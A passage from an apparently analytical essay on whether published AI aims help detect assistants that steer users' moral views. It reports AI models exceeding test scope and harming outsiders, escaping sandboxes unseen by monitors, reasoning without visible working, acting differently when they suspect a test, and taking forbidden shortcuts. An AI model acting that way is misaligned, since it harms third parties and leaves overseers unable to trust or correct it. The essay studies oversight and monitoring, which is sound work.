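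The rule depends on the model noticing what it is doing. A model that leaves religion out of its advice on grief because its training data did so has nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing. A model that was certain that fish matter might also be comfortable with its methods, as some campaigners are proud of theirs. Under the rule, Claude has to imagine disclosing its influence but doesn't have to tell Karin anything.

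Most users will never read the constitution. That may not matter much if journalists and researchers read it for them and the model behaves as the document describes.

### Why a published aim may not be the real one

Developers train a model by having it produce many answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This doesn't copy a document into the model. The scores depend on the model's behavior, and quite different aims can lead to the same behavior.

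Suppose one assistant aims to help people see the reasons on both sides, and another aims to get high scores. If the graders reward balance, both will give balanced answers about fish, and training will reinforce both aims. The difference may appear only after release, for instance when a user would clearly be more grateful for flattery. Asking the assistants what they value won't distinguish them, because both have learned from the constitution how Claude is supposed to answer.

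Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the document. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, provides evidence of this. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. A hacking exercise is very different from a conversation about salmon, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Claude manipulates anyone. But the test shows that a developer can publish its aims in good faith and still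 be surprised by what its model does.

### Reading what a model writes and computes

Reading a model's written reasoning to check its aims worked better when models had to write down most of their thinking. In AISI tests reported by 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding which fish studies to leave out of an answer is surely easier than solving those problems, so an assistant could do it without revealing it in its written reasoning.

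Recent models are also better at keeping a subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. In another AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but a model can steer someone's moral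 views through ordinary conversation.

The technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Anthropic's researchers therefore want to look inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand completely how models work internally to doing work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

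Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that uses two copies of the model. At any moment, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. One copy, V, turns the list into a written description. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the list. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

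R(V(h)) ≈ h

If R can recover the numbers from the text, the text must contain much of the same information. The descriptions can include things the model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation, even if it never mentions them. The tool might show that Karin's assistant had registered her low mood just before it brought up the footage. That alone wouldn't prove manipulation, since a kind adviser would notice her mood too. An investigator would want to find a link between her mood and the choice of footage.

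The main weakness is that training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could contain a false detail as long as R learned to use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked important findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

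Outsiders also need access to a model's internal activity to use such tools on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so independent researchers can examine those models. For closed models, the public mostly has to trust what the developer reports.

### Models that suspect a test

Another way to check a model is to give it chances to misbehave and see what it does. This is less informative if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

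A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't matter if it would have behaved the same way anyway. Anthropic's constitution calls for this consistency in a passage quoted in cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026): "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". But when Anthropic used tools that read models' internal activity, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

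A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into one, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An auditor who relied on the second figure would have put the problem at about a fifth of its size. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53% when the line was added. peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the task because it seemed likely to show a difference.

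A model that always suspected it was being tested might be safe, because it would also behave well with Karin. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real conversations. Auditors could make this harder by building tests from real conversations, with the users' permission. They might stop Karin's conversation where she asks whether fish feel pain, have the assistant write the next answer many times, and count how often it leaves out the studies that found no signs of pain. But the model, like the auditors, might still recognise steering only as a pattern over months. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work.

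### Choosing advisers and holding developers to account

Defenders of disclosure can reply that knowing what different AI systems are for helps people choose between them, even if it doesn't change how anyone reads a particular message. Brown describes hyder.ai, a chatbot built on Shia Islamic sources. Its founder thought general chatbots lacked the context to answer Shia Muslims accurately. Users know the chatbot's perspective from the start, and it is supposed to tell them where scholars disagree. Someone still has to decide which sources it treats as authoritative, but users can at least ask who decided.

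Openness about a chatbot's viewpoint helps people choose which one to use, and a ban on chatbots with a declared viewpoint would remove that benefit. But some people will use the information to avoid disagreement. A man who is sure that fish don't matter could pick the assistant whose published values suit him, and so never change his mind in ways he might have endorsed. Choice also helps only if the available systems differ, and the chatbots that Wynes and colleagues tested had much the same preference for existing policies.

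Organisations can compare systems more easily than individuals can. Karin won't ask 182 pairs of questions herself, but a consumer group could, and it could publish the results like crash-test ratings for cars. It could apply the religion study's method to moral questions in general, for example by asking one assistant whether to stop eating fish and, in a separate conversation, whether to start again.

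Published aims also let critics hold developers to their promises. The complaint about Anthropic's tests has more force because the company says it wants Claude to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. This works best when someone notices the harm. AISI saw that Mythos 5 had affected outsiders and published a report, and Anthropic investigated. But a user who never hears about four studies won't know to report that the AI left them out. Holding developers accountable for such omissions would require giving outside researchers some access to real conversations, while protecting users' privacy.

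### What disclosure would have to include

Labels and general warnings hardly block changes that people endorse, but in these experiments they did not measurably reduce any other influence either. A warning that worked might not be much better, because it could make people discount good and bad arguments alike. Suppose an honest conversation would raise Karin's rating of how much fish matter from 2 to 6 out of 10, and a steered one would raise it to 8. If a warning made her discount everything the assistant said by half, she would end up at 4 after the honest conversation and 5 after the steered one. She would resist some of the steering, but she would also lose half of what she could have learned from the honest conversation.

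A list of the studies the assistant left out would avoid that loss, because it should undo only the effect of the steering. A steering assistant can't be trusted to supply that list, so a separate system would have to read the conversation and search the research itself. That system could have its own biases, but it wouldn't need information about the assistant's aims to identify the missing studies.

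Timing may matter as well. In the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the bias after they had written did not undo its effect. So if someone keeps a view after being told only that the assistant was biased, that is weak evidence that they endorse it. They may keep the view simply because it has become theirs, and the bare statement gives them no new reason to reconsider it.
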